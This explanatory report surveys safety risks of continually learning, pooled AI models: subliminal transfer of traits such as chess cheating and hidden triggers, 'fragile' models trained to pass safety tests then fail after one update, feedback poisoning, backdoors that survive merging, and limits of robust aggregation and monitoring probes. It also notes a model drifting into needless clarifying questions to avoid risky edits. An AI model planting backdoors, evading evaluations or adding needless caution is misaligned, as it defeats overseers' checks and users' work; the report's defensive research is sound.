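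Later results suggest that Nief and colleagues went too far in concluding that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites follow-up work in which the link between the effect and the size of the LoRA add-on disappeared once the student had enough data and a suitable learning rate for each size. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model.

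Tang and colleagues also showed that a preference can pass between models without a common ancestor. They compared many students with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than 1 point.

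The gap is similar between larger models from different companies. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a copy of Qwen trained on one million number lists from another Qwen model with a preference for cats named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama model trained on the same lists did so in a few per cent. Some earlier studies found that traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers, and the logs of copies at work would consist mostly of text and code.

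### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for cats is harmless, and a developer could create it with a one-line instruction. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits pass in the same way, using copies of the same model in each test.

| What the teacher had | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
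| Habit of cheating at chess | cheated in 10.9% of games | cheated in 58.3% of games |
| Habit of answering in French when a prompt contains a woman's name | not reported | 23.5% with a woman's name, 0% with a man's |

The students learned letter counting from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the two habits from lists of numbers. The French habit is the most worrying, because the student learned both a behaviour and its trigger from data that contained neither. In all three cases the trait was weaker in the student than in the teacher.

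How much the student learned also depended on what it trained on. In a fourth experiment, the teacher had learned to imitate an arbitrary mathematical function. The student learned part of the function when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words. When it trained only on the words the teacher produced, it learned the format of the answers but not the function.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern with misalignment. When a misaligned teacher wrote the training text, the student picked up more of its misalignment by learning from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word than by learning only from the words the teacher chose. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. A misaligned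 teacher could still steer the student towards misalignment, and filtering out 15 to 20 per cent of the samples did not prevent this.

Another defence is to penalize the student for departing from its ancestor's predictions, heavily at first and less later. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the penalty substantially reduced unwanted traits in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, while the students still learned most of the intended task. It also worked more consistently than paraphrasing the training text. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit network, a similar penalty mostly delayed the effect, and accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 per cent.

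A company that retrains its model on its copies' logs would meet the main condition for subliminal learning, because the copies and the retrained model have the same ancestor. Resetting the copies' weights every night would not fully protect the company if training on their logs had already passed drift to the next version. Combining logs from thousands of copies might partly cancel out individual quirks, as averaging does in the toy model, but drift that all the copies share would be in all the logs. The experiments so far used one teacher with one strong trait, so they don't show how much of a weak, shared drift would pass to the new model.

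## Does a safety test still count after the model is updated?

Evaluators test one set of weights. Their result is still evidence about the updated weights, because most of a model's behaviour usually stays the same after an update. But this evidence gets weaker as updates add up, and in the worst case a single small update on harmless data can make it worthless.

### Why tests assume a fixed model

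Developers usually finish training a model, test it, freeze its weights and release it, so the weights in use are the ones the evaluators tested. Users may find failures that the tests missed, but those failures were there from the start, and the evaluators can reproduce them by running the same file. If the weights change every day, an update may have introduced a failure only hours ago, and the version that passed the test may no longer be running anywhere.

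In her 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static base model. One example is training a model after pretraining on feedback about its answers. Later learning could overwrite the habits the model gains from this training, just as it can overwrite facts. Chan also draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pictured beliefs as a web in which revising one can mean revising others. If models are like this, training a model on one subject might change its answers on subjects nobody thought to retest.

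In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says that almost all current alignment techniques try to make frozen weights behave well, and that he knows of little research on keeping a model safe through constant updates. He compares the problem to raising children. Parents can't control everything their children will learn, so they can only hope to have taught them enough common sense and basic values.

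### One harmless-looking update

In a black-box test, the evaluator sends a model questions and reads the answers but can't inspect its weights. Suppose a model never gives any answer on a list of forbidden ones. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that no black-box test, even one with unlimited questions, can establish that this will still be true after one more training step. The result holds for any list of forbidden answers and, apart from some special cases, for any training data, including data unrelated to the list.

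Models with different weights can produce the same answers and still react differently to an update. As a simple example, suppose one model computes 2 × 6 and another computes 3 × 4, so both output 12. If an update adds 1 to the first number in each, the first model outputs 18 and the second outputs 16. Someone who had seen only the 12 could not have predicted which result a model would give.

Bakman and colleagues also showed that this can happen in language models. They trained "fragile" versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) to pass safety tests and then fail after an update. The update was a single training step, usually on 32 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The table shows how often each model responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests, depending on the data in the update.

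| | Before the update | Same instructions as in fragile training | Another instruction dataset | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. After the update, the fragile Llama also began to answer trivia questions dishonestly, so its accuracy fell from 54.9 to 6.2 per cent, and both fragile models revealed information that they had withheld before.

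These models were deliberately trained to be fragile, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training has this effect. The same updates hardly changed the ordinary Llama and lowered the ordinary Mistral's score by at most 7 points. The fragile models also mostly stayed safe after an update on maths problems. When Bakman and colleagues made the training step ten times smaller, they could no longer produce a model that passed the tests and then failed after an update.

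The proof also concerns pairs of models that give exactly the same answers before the update. The fragile and ordinary language models did not answer identically, so a thorough enough test might have found a difference between them. Bakman and colleagues reply that anyone who knows a test's questions can train a fragile model to pass it.

The result therefore matters most when evaluators can't trust whoever trained the model, for example when a company downloads an open model and keeps training it on its own data. A developer that controls its own training has less reason to expect a small update to make its model unsafe, but milder versions of the problem do occur by accident. Bakman and colleagues cite earlier work in which overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples was enough to make it stop refusing harmful requests.

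### A new version every five hours

At the pace of Cursor's five-hour cycle, a developer would release 1,752 versions a year. If a thorough safety evaluation takes two weeks, the developer will have released another 67 versions by the time it ends. A team that evaluates one version at a time would thoroughly test only 26 a year, and the rest would be released with only the quick tests that fit into five hours.

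Suppose that each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a harmful change that the quick tests miss, and that the updates are independent. Then

chance of at least one in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,752 ≈ 83%

The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.01 per cent, the chance of a harmful change within a year is 16 per cent, and at 1 per cent such a change is practically certain.

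Releasing less often would not reduce the yearly risk if the risk of each release grows in proportion to how much the model has learned since the last one. A weekly release would contain about 34 times as much learning as a five-hour one, so its chance of containing a harmful change would be 3.3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Over 52 weekly releases, the chance of at least one harmful change would be 83 per cent, the same as with five-hour releases. It would be 5 per cent if each weekly release carried only a 0.1 per cent risk. Releasing less often helps mainly because it gives evaluators time to find a harmful change before users do.

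The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A badly designed reward pushes every update in the same direction, so harmful changes may appear in many consecutive updates or in none. Cursor noticed one such shift while monitoring Composer, which had started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. If a habit like this grows a little with each release, comparing each version only with the one before may never reveal a difference large enough to stop a release.

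Finally, the formula counts a harmful change even if a later update removes it. A harmful change that lasts five hours is much less serious than one that lasts a year, unless the model does something irreversible in those hours.

### Regular inspections or rules for each release?

Patel concludes that governments should not set rules for pre-release testing now. Many proposals focus on the moment between training and release, which he expects to become meaningless once models learn from millions of sessions a day. If governments want to evaluate developers, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He also thinks nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, so rules written today could lock in an outdated approach.

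Inspections at fixed intervals would suit a model that never stops changing, but they would find problems late and could miss some. If a harmful change is made at a random time, the next inspection starts an average of 15 days later on a monthly schedule and 46 days later on a quarterly one. With a release every five hours, 73 or 219 versions would come out before the inspection starts, and another 67 would come out during a two-week evaluation.

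A rule can also base testing requirements on how much a model has changed instead of on when its developer releases it. A small daily update could go out after quick tests, while a large gain in ability or a big shift in behaviour would require a full evaluation. Pre-release testing would then still be useful even if the model never stops learning, though someone has to decide which changes are significant.

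Patel worries about acting too soon. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes this worry as one side of an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. It argues that laws such as California's reduce the problem by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks and letting officials check those disclosures, which produces evidence for later rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Patel's objection is strong against a law that requires the same long test before every release, but weaker against one that requires disclosure.

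### How the law treats a modified model

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's updates to its own model don't create a new model. The European Commission's guidelines count all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). All 1,752 versions would therefore count as one model. The provider's duties continue through that lifecycle, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date.

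Providers of the most capable models can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code calls for lighter tests at certain trigger points, and for a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market and again before the provider updates its report on the model.

The rules are different for a company that modifies someone else's model. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says such a company may itself become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 calculations, the company would have to use more than 10^25, far more than normal fine-tuning uses. Even then, its duties cover only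 the modification.

The computation used in an update is a poor measure of how much the model's safety has changed, since Bakman and colleagues' fragile models failed after one training step on 32 examples. However, the one-third threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

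California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

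If every five-hour release counted as substantial, a developer would have to publish 1,752 reports a year. If none did, the model could drift far from the version described in its last report. Suppose a developer treats a rise of 5 percentage points in harmful answers as substantial, and each release adds 0.1 points. No release crosses the threshold when compared with the one before it, but after 50 releases, or about ten days, the total rise is 5 points. The section doesn't specify which earlier version a developer should use for comparison. A developer could catch this gradual rise by comparing each release with the last version that went through a full assessment.

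The law is also unclear about changes made by outsiders. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, asked whose modifications count, and the enacted wording still doesn't specify.

Continual learning could bring some models under the law after their release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that calculations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the law's threshold of 10^26. A model that took 9 × 10^25 calculations to train and uses another 10^23 a day to learn from its work would reach the threshold after 100 days.

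New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the act close to California's law. Its disclosure section (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) also applies to "substantially modified" models and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks what that means.

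Both states already have something like the quarterly schedule that Patel suggests. Every three months, large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the developers write these summaries themselves, so they aren't inspections, and the summaries don't cover public use. A California developer can choose a different reasonable schedule, but a New York developer needs a state office to agree to one, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). New York developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

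These laws are less rigid than Patel fears. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. From 2028, New York's office will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes. A definition of "substantially modified" that suits yearly releases could therefore change when models start to learn every day.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

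Software engineers have long faced a version of this problem. After changing a program, they rerun old tests to check that nothing has broken, a practice called regression testing. To save time, they trace which parts of the program depend on the edited code and run only the tests for those parts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* that this tracing doesn't work for a retrained neural network, because retraining changes the weights, not the code.

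Qin and colleagues studied simulated robots that use separate neural networks to reach, grasp, lift and place an object. When they replaced one network, they could test it alone or test the whole sequence, which took more effort. Their best method tested the new network alone and ran the full test only if the result was close. On a two-armed task, it made the right decision in 39 of 48 cases, compared with 36 when always running the full test, and took half the effort. The three-case difference could be luck, but halving the effort without losing accuracy is useful.

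They also tried to predict which network mattered most by measuring how differently the candidates behaved, but this failed. A small difference in behaviour can matter a great deal if the rest of the task depends on it. The study measured the robots' success at tasks, not their safety. Also, an averaged language model has no separate parts that a tester could check individually.

For language models, a developer could use the new training data to choose which tests to run. Li and colleagues found that after bad training, models behave harmfully most often on prompts similar to that training. If an update comes mostly from accounting work, the developer can run extra tests on accounting, along with a random sample of everything else.

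Quick tests can rule out common failures but not rare ones. Even ruling out a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions takes about 3,000 test sessions, or more than 5 million a year if the developer repeats this for every release. If the tests also wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless releases, the developer will have to investigate about 18 false alarms a year.

### Releasing to a few instances first

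A developer can update a small share of instances and watch them before updating the rest. Suppose a model handles ten million sessions a day and an update makes it fail in one of every 1,000 sessions. If all instances receive the update at once, about 2,100 sessions will fail in the next five hours. If only 1 per cent receive it, about 21 will fail, which is enough for the developer to notice if the failures are easy to recognize.

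The trial is less useful for finding rare failures, because it covers only about 21,000 sessions in five hours. It will also miss failures that depend on a later date or on a kind of customer not included in the trial.

A longer trial would catch more faults, but it conflicts with frequent updates. If the developer watches every version for a day and still produces one every five hours, about five versions will be being tested at once. Each is trained from the one before, so a fault in the oldest is probably in all the others too.

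### Limiting how far the model moves

Limiting the size of each update prevents large jumps in the weights. Bakman and colleagues' results give some support for such a limit, because their method stopped working with a very small step. But they tested only three step sizes on two small models, so their results don't show what limit would be safe for a larger model.

Many small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose each update moves the weights by a distance of 1. If all 1,752 updates in a year point the same way, the model moves by 1,752. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the model typically moves by only √1,752, or about 42. A faulty reward pushes updates in the same direction, so a limit on the size of each update is least effective against the drift it causes.

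It would be better to limit how far the model can move from the last version that passed a full evaluation. When the model reached the limit, the developer would have to evaluate it again before it could learn more. But the limit would block useful learning as well as harmful drift. Distance is also only a rough guide to danger, since a short move in one direction can change behaviour more than a long move in another.

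### Looking inside before and after

An evaluator with access to the weights can try out an update in advance, which black-box tests can't do. Because weights are so easy to copy, the evaluator can duplicate the tested model, train the duplicate briefly on the kind of data it will handle in use, and repeat the safety tests. This would have exposed the fragile Llama if the trial data had been ordinary instructions, but probably not if it had been maths problems. The evaluator would therefore have to try several kinds of data, and could still miss the kind that reveals a problem.

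Bakman and colleagues also call for tests that look inside the model. One way is to run the same prompts through the old and new versions and compare their internal signals. This is more practical than subtracting the old weights from the new ones, which gives up to a trillion small differences that nobody can read. A developer could measure how far each update moves the signals in a direction known to go with misalignment, and hold back any update that moves them too far. In principle, this could reveal a growing problem before it affects many answers.

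Such a check can find only the kinds of change it tests for. A monitor that tracked only the direction Li and colleagues found for bad medical advice would probably have missed the change caused by insecure code. Comparing signals also doesn't solve the hair-trigger problem on its own, because the dangerous change appears only after the next update. The developer would have to repeat the comparison after every update.

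## Can a harmful update be caught before every copy has it?

Pooling is a good stage at which to look for harmful updates, because it merges many contributions into one model. An operator that examines each contribution before merging it can stop many of the harmful ones. But a strict filter also discards unusual lessons, which are often the ones most worth pooling, and some privacy methods prevent the operator from examining individual contributions.

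### How contributors can change a shared model

Research on this problem developed around federated averaging, the method that phone keyboards use. Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it might send anything, whether because of a fault, bad data or malice. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine contributor can set the average to any value. If four contributors each change a weight by 1 and a fifth sends 96, the mean is 20. If the fifth sends 4,996 instead, the mean is 1,000. The proof covers every fixed weighted sum of updates, so task arithmetic has the same weakness.

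People without access to the weights can also change a shared model if its developer trains it on their feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings could make a model give everyone false facts or less secure code, while its scores on a standard benchmark barely changed. The models had 7 billion weights, and in one of the main tests the bad examples made up 10 per cent of the 2,000 training examples. A large company's feedback data would contain a much smaller share, but Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that the effect depends on the number of bad examples, not their share. If that holds for feedback, adding a million honest users would not dilute the harm. Averaging a million updates of equal size, by contrast, would shrink a single bad update to a millionth of its size.

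Contributors can cause a harmful update without meaning to. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with people who unknowingly have toxic text on their devices, and cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to corrupt a common method of preference training. When a company runs all the copies itself, the copies are the contributors, and any customer whose sessions are used for training could cause a harmful update.

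### Rules that ignore outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme updates can't move far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two such rules. One is the median, which the server takes separately for each weight. The other is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. For the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96, the median is 1, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping one value at each end.

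Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates instead of single weights. If there are n contributors and at most f of them are bad, the server does the following:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours.
3. Adopt the update with the smallest total.

With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours. An update of 1 scores 0, and the update of 96 scores 2 × 95² = 18,050, so the server adopts 1. The table shows how many bad contributors each rule can tolerate when all the honest ones learn from the same kind of data.

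| Rule | Bad contributors tolerated out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20 per cent at each end | 20 |
| Krum | 48 |
| Median | 49 |

Tolerating bad contributors doesn't make them harmless. For simple bowl-shaped losses, Yin and colleagues show that no rule can reduce the error below roughly

(1 ÷ √n) × (α + 1 ÷ √m)

Here m is the number of contributors, n is now the number of examples each one has, and α is the share of contributors that are bad. With 10,000 contributors, all honest, the second factor is 0.01. If a tenth of them are bad, it rises to 0.11, about the same as for 80 honest contributors. So even the best possible rule could lose most of the benefit of pooling.

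### When honest contributors differ

Copies that do different jobs don't learn from the same kind of data, and this makes bad updates harder to identify. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that no rule can guarantee a good result unless

share of bad contributors < 1 ÷ (2 + B²)

B measures how fast the differences between honest contributors' gradients grow with the size of their average gradient. The limit on the share of bad contributors is one half when B is 0, a third when B is 1 and a sixth when B is 2. The unavoidable error also rises steeply near the limit. With 100 contributors and B = 2, the lower bound on the error is 16 times as high with 16 bad contributors as with 10.

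A bad minority of copies can look exactly like an honest minority with unusual experience. Suppose 20 of 100 copies send an update that makes the model approve a certain supplier's invoices without checking them. Those 20 might be the only copies that deal with this supplier and have learned that its invoices are always correct, or somebody might have misled them. The updates could be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the updates can give the right result in both.

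Operators may also sample contributors to save bandwidth, which creates another problem. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that bad contributors can be a majority in some rounds even if they are a minority overall, and that no robust rule can then use that round's updates to tell the two groups apart reliably. Suppose 20 per cent of a large pool is bad and the operator picks ten contributors at random every night. Bad contributors would be a majority on only 0.6 per cent of nights, but the chance of at least one such night in a year would be 90 per cent. Picking 100 contributors a night would nearly eliminate this risk.

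### What robust rules throw away

The update of 96 might come from an attacker, or from the only copy that has met a rare and important problem. Taking the median discards it either way. Averaging would nearly erase the lesson about the rare payroll fault in the earlier example, but the median would remove it entirely, and no choice of λ could bring it back.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this drawback in an experiment with no attackers. Twenty contributors trained a network to read handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the contributors had different mixes of digits.

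| Rule | Same mixture for everyone | Different mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Karimireddy and colleagues explain that an accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits and ignoring the others. An operator that looked only at overall accuracy could find that figure tolerable and not notice that the model had failed to learn most of what the contributors could teach it.

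Centred clipping did much better because it limits each update's influence instead of rejecting the update. The server starts from a guess at the average and pulls any update that lies beyond a set distance from the guess back to that distance. In the example, with a guess of 1 and a limit of 2, the update of 96 counts as 3 and the result is 1.4. A rare lesson therefore survives in weakened form, but so does a harmful update.

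Another remedy is to put the contributors into random groups, average the updates within each group and apply a robust rule to the group averages. Karimireddy and colleagues call this bucketing. The group averages differ less than the individual updates, so the rule is less likely to reject an honest contribution as an outlier. But one bad contributor can corrupt a whole group's average. If 5 per cent of contributors are bad and each group has four members, up to 20 per cent of the groups could contain one. Krum's guarantee requires this share to be below a quarter, while the median's requires it to be below a half.

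Filtering updates by size can be especially likely to remove honest updates from the people a model serves worst. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of federated learning that enlarges these people's updates to give them more influence. A filter that rejected large updates removed 22 to 36 per cent of the honest updates from the fifth of contributors with the highest loss, and caught only 61 to 69 per cent of malicious updates.

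Their alternative requires the server to have 20 trusted, labelled examples of each class. The server works out what update each class would produce and checks whether a contributed update could be a mixture of these. This filter wrongly rejected 0 to 9.7 per cent of the high-loss contributors' updates and caught 86 to nearly 100 per cent of the malicious ones. It still failed against some attacks, including one designed to evade it that reduced accuracy on small pictures from 82.4 to 65.6 per cent. The method also seems poorly suited to finding new knowledge, since an update that taught the model something unlike any of the trusted examples would look suspicious.

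A server that is too cautious can also reject honest updates. In one test, Sun and colleagues configured the server for four malicious updates per round, then reduced the real number from four to none. With fewer malicious updates to reject, the server rejected honest ones, and the share of honest contributors' intended influence that survived fell from 84 to 61 per cent in the worst case. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the operator would have had little reason to notice.

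### Harmful updates that look ordinary

Most of this research used small classifiers, where an attack usually shows up as wrong answers, but a language model can become less safe without getting worse at its tasks. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated federated training of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, in which some contributors trained their LoRA add-ons on harmful conversations. An automated judge then rated the final model's answers to harmful requests, and the table shows how many it considered safe.

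| Malicious contributors | How the server combined updates | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Mean | 75.8% |
| 2 of 10 | Mean | 20.8% |
| 3 of 10 | Mean | 14.8% |
| 3 of 10 | Trimmed mean | 11.4% |
| 3 of 10 | Multi-Krum | 20.6% |
| 3 of 10 | Best version of Tao and colleagues' probe | 77.1% |

Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, hardly helped, even though three malicious contributors in ten is well below the limit for Krum. The model scored higher for general usefulness with three malicious contributors than with none (3.18 against 2.72), so the unsafe model would have looked better on a test of quality alone.

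The probe worked because it detected signs of harmful training instead of outliers. Before the federated training began, Tao and colleagues trained the probe, a simple classifier, on updates they had labelled harmless or malicious. It uses the changes in the first layer of each add-on to estimate the probability that the update is malicious, and the server gives suspicious updates less weight. In principle, an unusual but harmless update could therefore get through.

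Such a probe needs labelled examples of harm, so it may miss unlabelled kinds of harm. It also became less reliable as training went on, because the updates changed as the shared model did. Two versions of the defence therefore stop adjusting each contributor's trust level after the early rounds, which would be a serious weakness if an honest contributor later began sending harmful updates. In the third version, each contributor also trains a separate add-on that always starts from the same point and is used only for inspection. This avoids the drift caused by changes in the shared model, but the server has to rely on contributors to train the add-on honestly.

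### Privacy against inspection

All these filters require access to individual updates, but an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Secure aggregation hides the updates from the server so that it can compute only their sum. Suppose Anna's update is 3 and Ben's is 5. Their phones share a random number, say 812, which Anna's phone adds to her update and Ben's subtracts from his. The server receives 815 and −807. Neither number reveals anything about the update behind it, but they add up to the correct total of 8. With more contributors, each phone shares a different random number with each of many others.

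Hiding individual updates from the server works well with averaging, which needs only their sum. It rules out Tao and colleagues' probe, Krum and the ordinary median, because the server can't classify, compare or rank the updates. If the new model turns out to be harmful, the server also can't identify which update to leave out, so it has to discard the whole round. Suppose each of 1,000 contributors has a 0.1 per cent chance of sending a harmful update on a given night. At least one would do so on 63 per cent of nights, and discarding those rounds would lose most of what the contributors learned.

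The operator could compromise by using secure aggregation within groups and letting the server inspect each group's total. With groups of 50, only about one group in 20 would contain a harmful update on a given night, so the operator could reject those groups and keep the rest. However, each person would be hidden among 50 people instead of 1,000. A harmful update would also be harder to detect, because it would make up only a fiftieth of its group's average.

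Contributors could instead check their own data before training on it. *FedDetox* proposes removing toxic examples on the device, so that the raw data never leaves it. But the best safety filters are too large for phones. Simple ones, such as keyword lists, often miss subtle attempts to get round a model's safety training, as *FedDetox* notes. Filtering on the device suits contributors who pass on bad data by accident, but it does little against someone who can switch the filter off.

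Devices could also limit the size of their updates before hiding them, and ideally prove cryptographically that they did. This would stop a single contributor from sending 96 when everyone else sends 1, but it wouldn't catch a harmful update of normal size.

A company that pools only its own copies has less need for any of this, because it already holds their updates and can examine every one. But examining updates conflicts with privacy again if its customers insist that nobody at the company can learn anything from their sessions.

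### Can merging remove a backdoor?

Averaging sometimes protects a model without anyone inspecting it. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) found that merging models that contained backdoors with other models made the triggers work about 75 per cent less often on average. The table shows results for one type of backdoor in a small model that judges whether film reviews are positive.

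| Merged with | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| One clean model trained on the same reviews | 59.3% |
| Four models with different backdoors | 17.3% |
| Those four and the clean model | 12.7% |
| One clean model trained on reviews from IMDB | 99.5% |
| Three clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews | 13.1% |

A clean model gives the attacker's preferred answer 8.6 per cent of the time by mistake, so the best merges removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Merging in models that had their own backdoors also helped, because each backdoor was in only one of the five models and averaging weakened every backdoor. Accuracy on normal reviews hardly changed.

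The IMDB result shows that merging with a single clean model can give no protection. The length of training also matters. When Arora and colleagues merged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean one trained for three, the trigger still worked 67.3 per cent of the time. This fits the finding that a larger update can dominate a merge. The protection comes from outnumbering the backdoor, so it should fail if many copies have the same backdoor, for example because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

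Attackers can also design backdoors to survive merging. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain that one compromised contributor can be enough to put a backdoor into a merged image model, even if the attacker has no access to the rest of the merging process. A defender could try to subtract the part of the update that causes the backdoor, but this often damages useful skills because the weights responsible for each are hard to separate.

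Zhu and colleagues propose training an extra update that teaches the model to ignore disturbances resembling a trigger, and then mixing it in:

repaired model = ancestor + (1 − α) × merged update + α × protective update

The defender chooses α, here the strength of the repair, and doesn't need to know which contributor was malicious or what the trigger was. The tests used image models, so it is unclear how well this would work for a language model acting as an agent.

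### Testing the parts and the whole

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that models that each pass safety tests can be made to yield an unsafe model when merged. The operator therefore has to test the merged model too, before any copy loads it. It only has to test the combination it intends to release, since testing every possible combination would be impossible.

Testing only the merged model isn't enough either. Averaging can weaken a harmful update until a test misses it, but the same fault can still build up if it recurs every night. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that developers must look for backdoors and try to remove them before and after merging. In its experiments, fine-tuning the merged model greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, to below 25 per cent, but did not eliminate it.

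A safety test that takes 3,000 sessions for one model would take 3 million for 1,000 separate contributions, so an operator could run a quick probe on each contribution and save the long test for the merged model. A backdoor could still pass both if its trigger never comes up in testing and the probe wasn't trained on similar backdoors.

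## What can overseers still trace, stop and undo?

When an AI system misbehaves, its overseers want to find the cause, stop the behaviour and repair the model. This is fairly simple with one frozen model. It gets harder when copies pool what they learn, because the copy that introduced a fault, the copies that show it and the version that needs repair can all be different.

### What exactly are they overseeing?

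Suppose an agent that handles invoices approves a fraudulent one. Overseers can respond at four levels, and each response leaves something behind.

| Level | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | End the session | Other instances with the same weights |
| Set of weights | Withdraw this version everywhere | Later versions trained from it |
| Line of descent | Withdraw its descendants too | The reward or data that caused the fault |
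| Pooling process | Correct the reward or exclude the data | Versions that have already learned the fault |

Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the cause was in the pooling process. Withdrawing one version would have helped only briefly, because the next version would have learned the same habit from the same reward.

Some researchers avoid the choice by overseeing actions instead. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that independent parties confirm the real-world preconditions of an important action before it goes ahead. For an invoice, the warehouse might have to confirm that the goods arrived. The idea comes from human institutions, which often ask for evidence instead of examining someone's reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on the authority an agent holds when it acts, and proposes that this authority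 shrink whenever one agent hands work to another. Both approaches work whatever weights an agent has, so merging doesn't undermine them. But they don't repair the model, and someone has to decide in advance which actions need this protection.

### Tracing a fault to one copy

When copies of a model are merged by averaging their weights, the merged file doesn't show how much a weight changed in each copy. If merging four copies raised a weight by 0.02, it may have risen by 0.02 in every copy, or by 0.08 in one and not at all in the others.

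To find which copy caused a fault in a merged model, the operator must have kept the ancestor's weights, each copy's update, and the exact merging recipe, including any random choices. It can then rebuild the merge without a suspect copy and see whether the fault disappears. If one of 1,000 copies is responsible, the operator can find it in about ten rebuilds by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. It can then read that copy's logs to see what the copy experienced.

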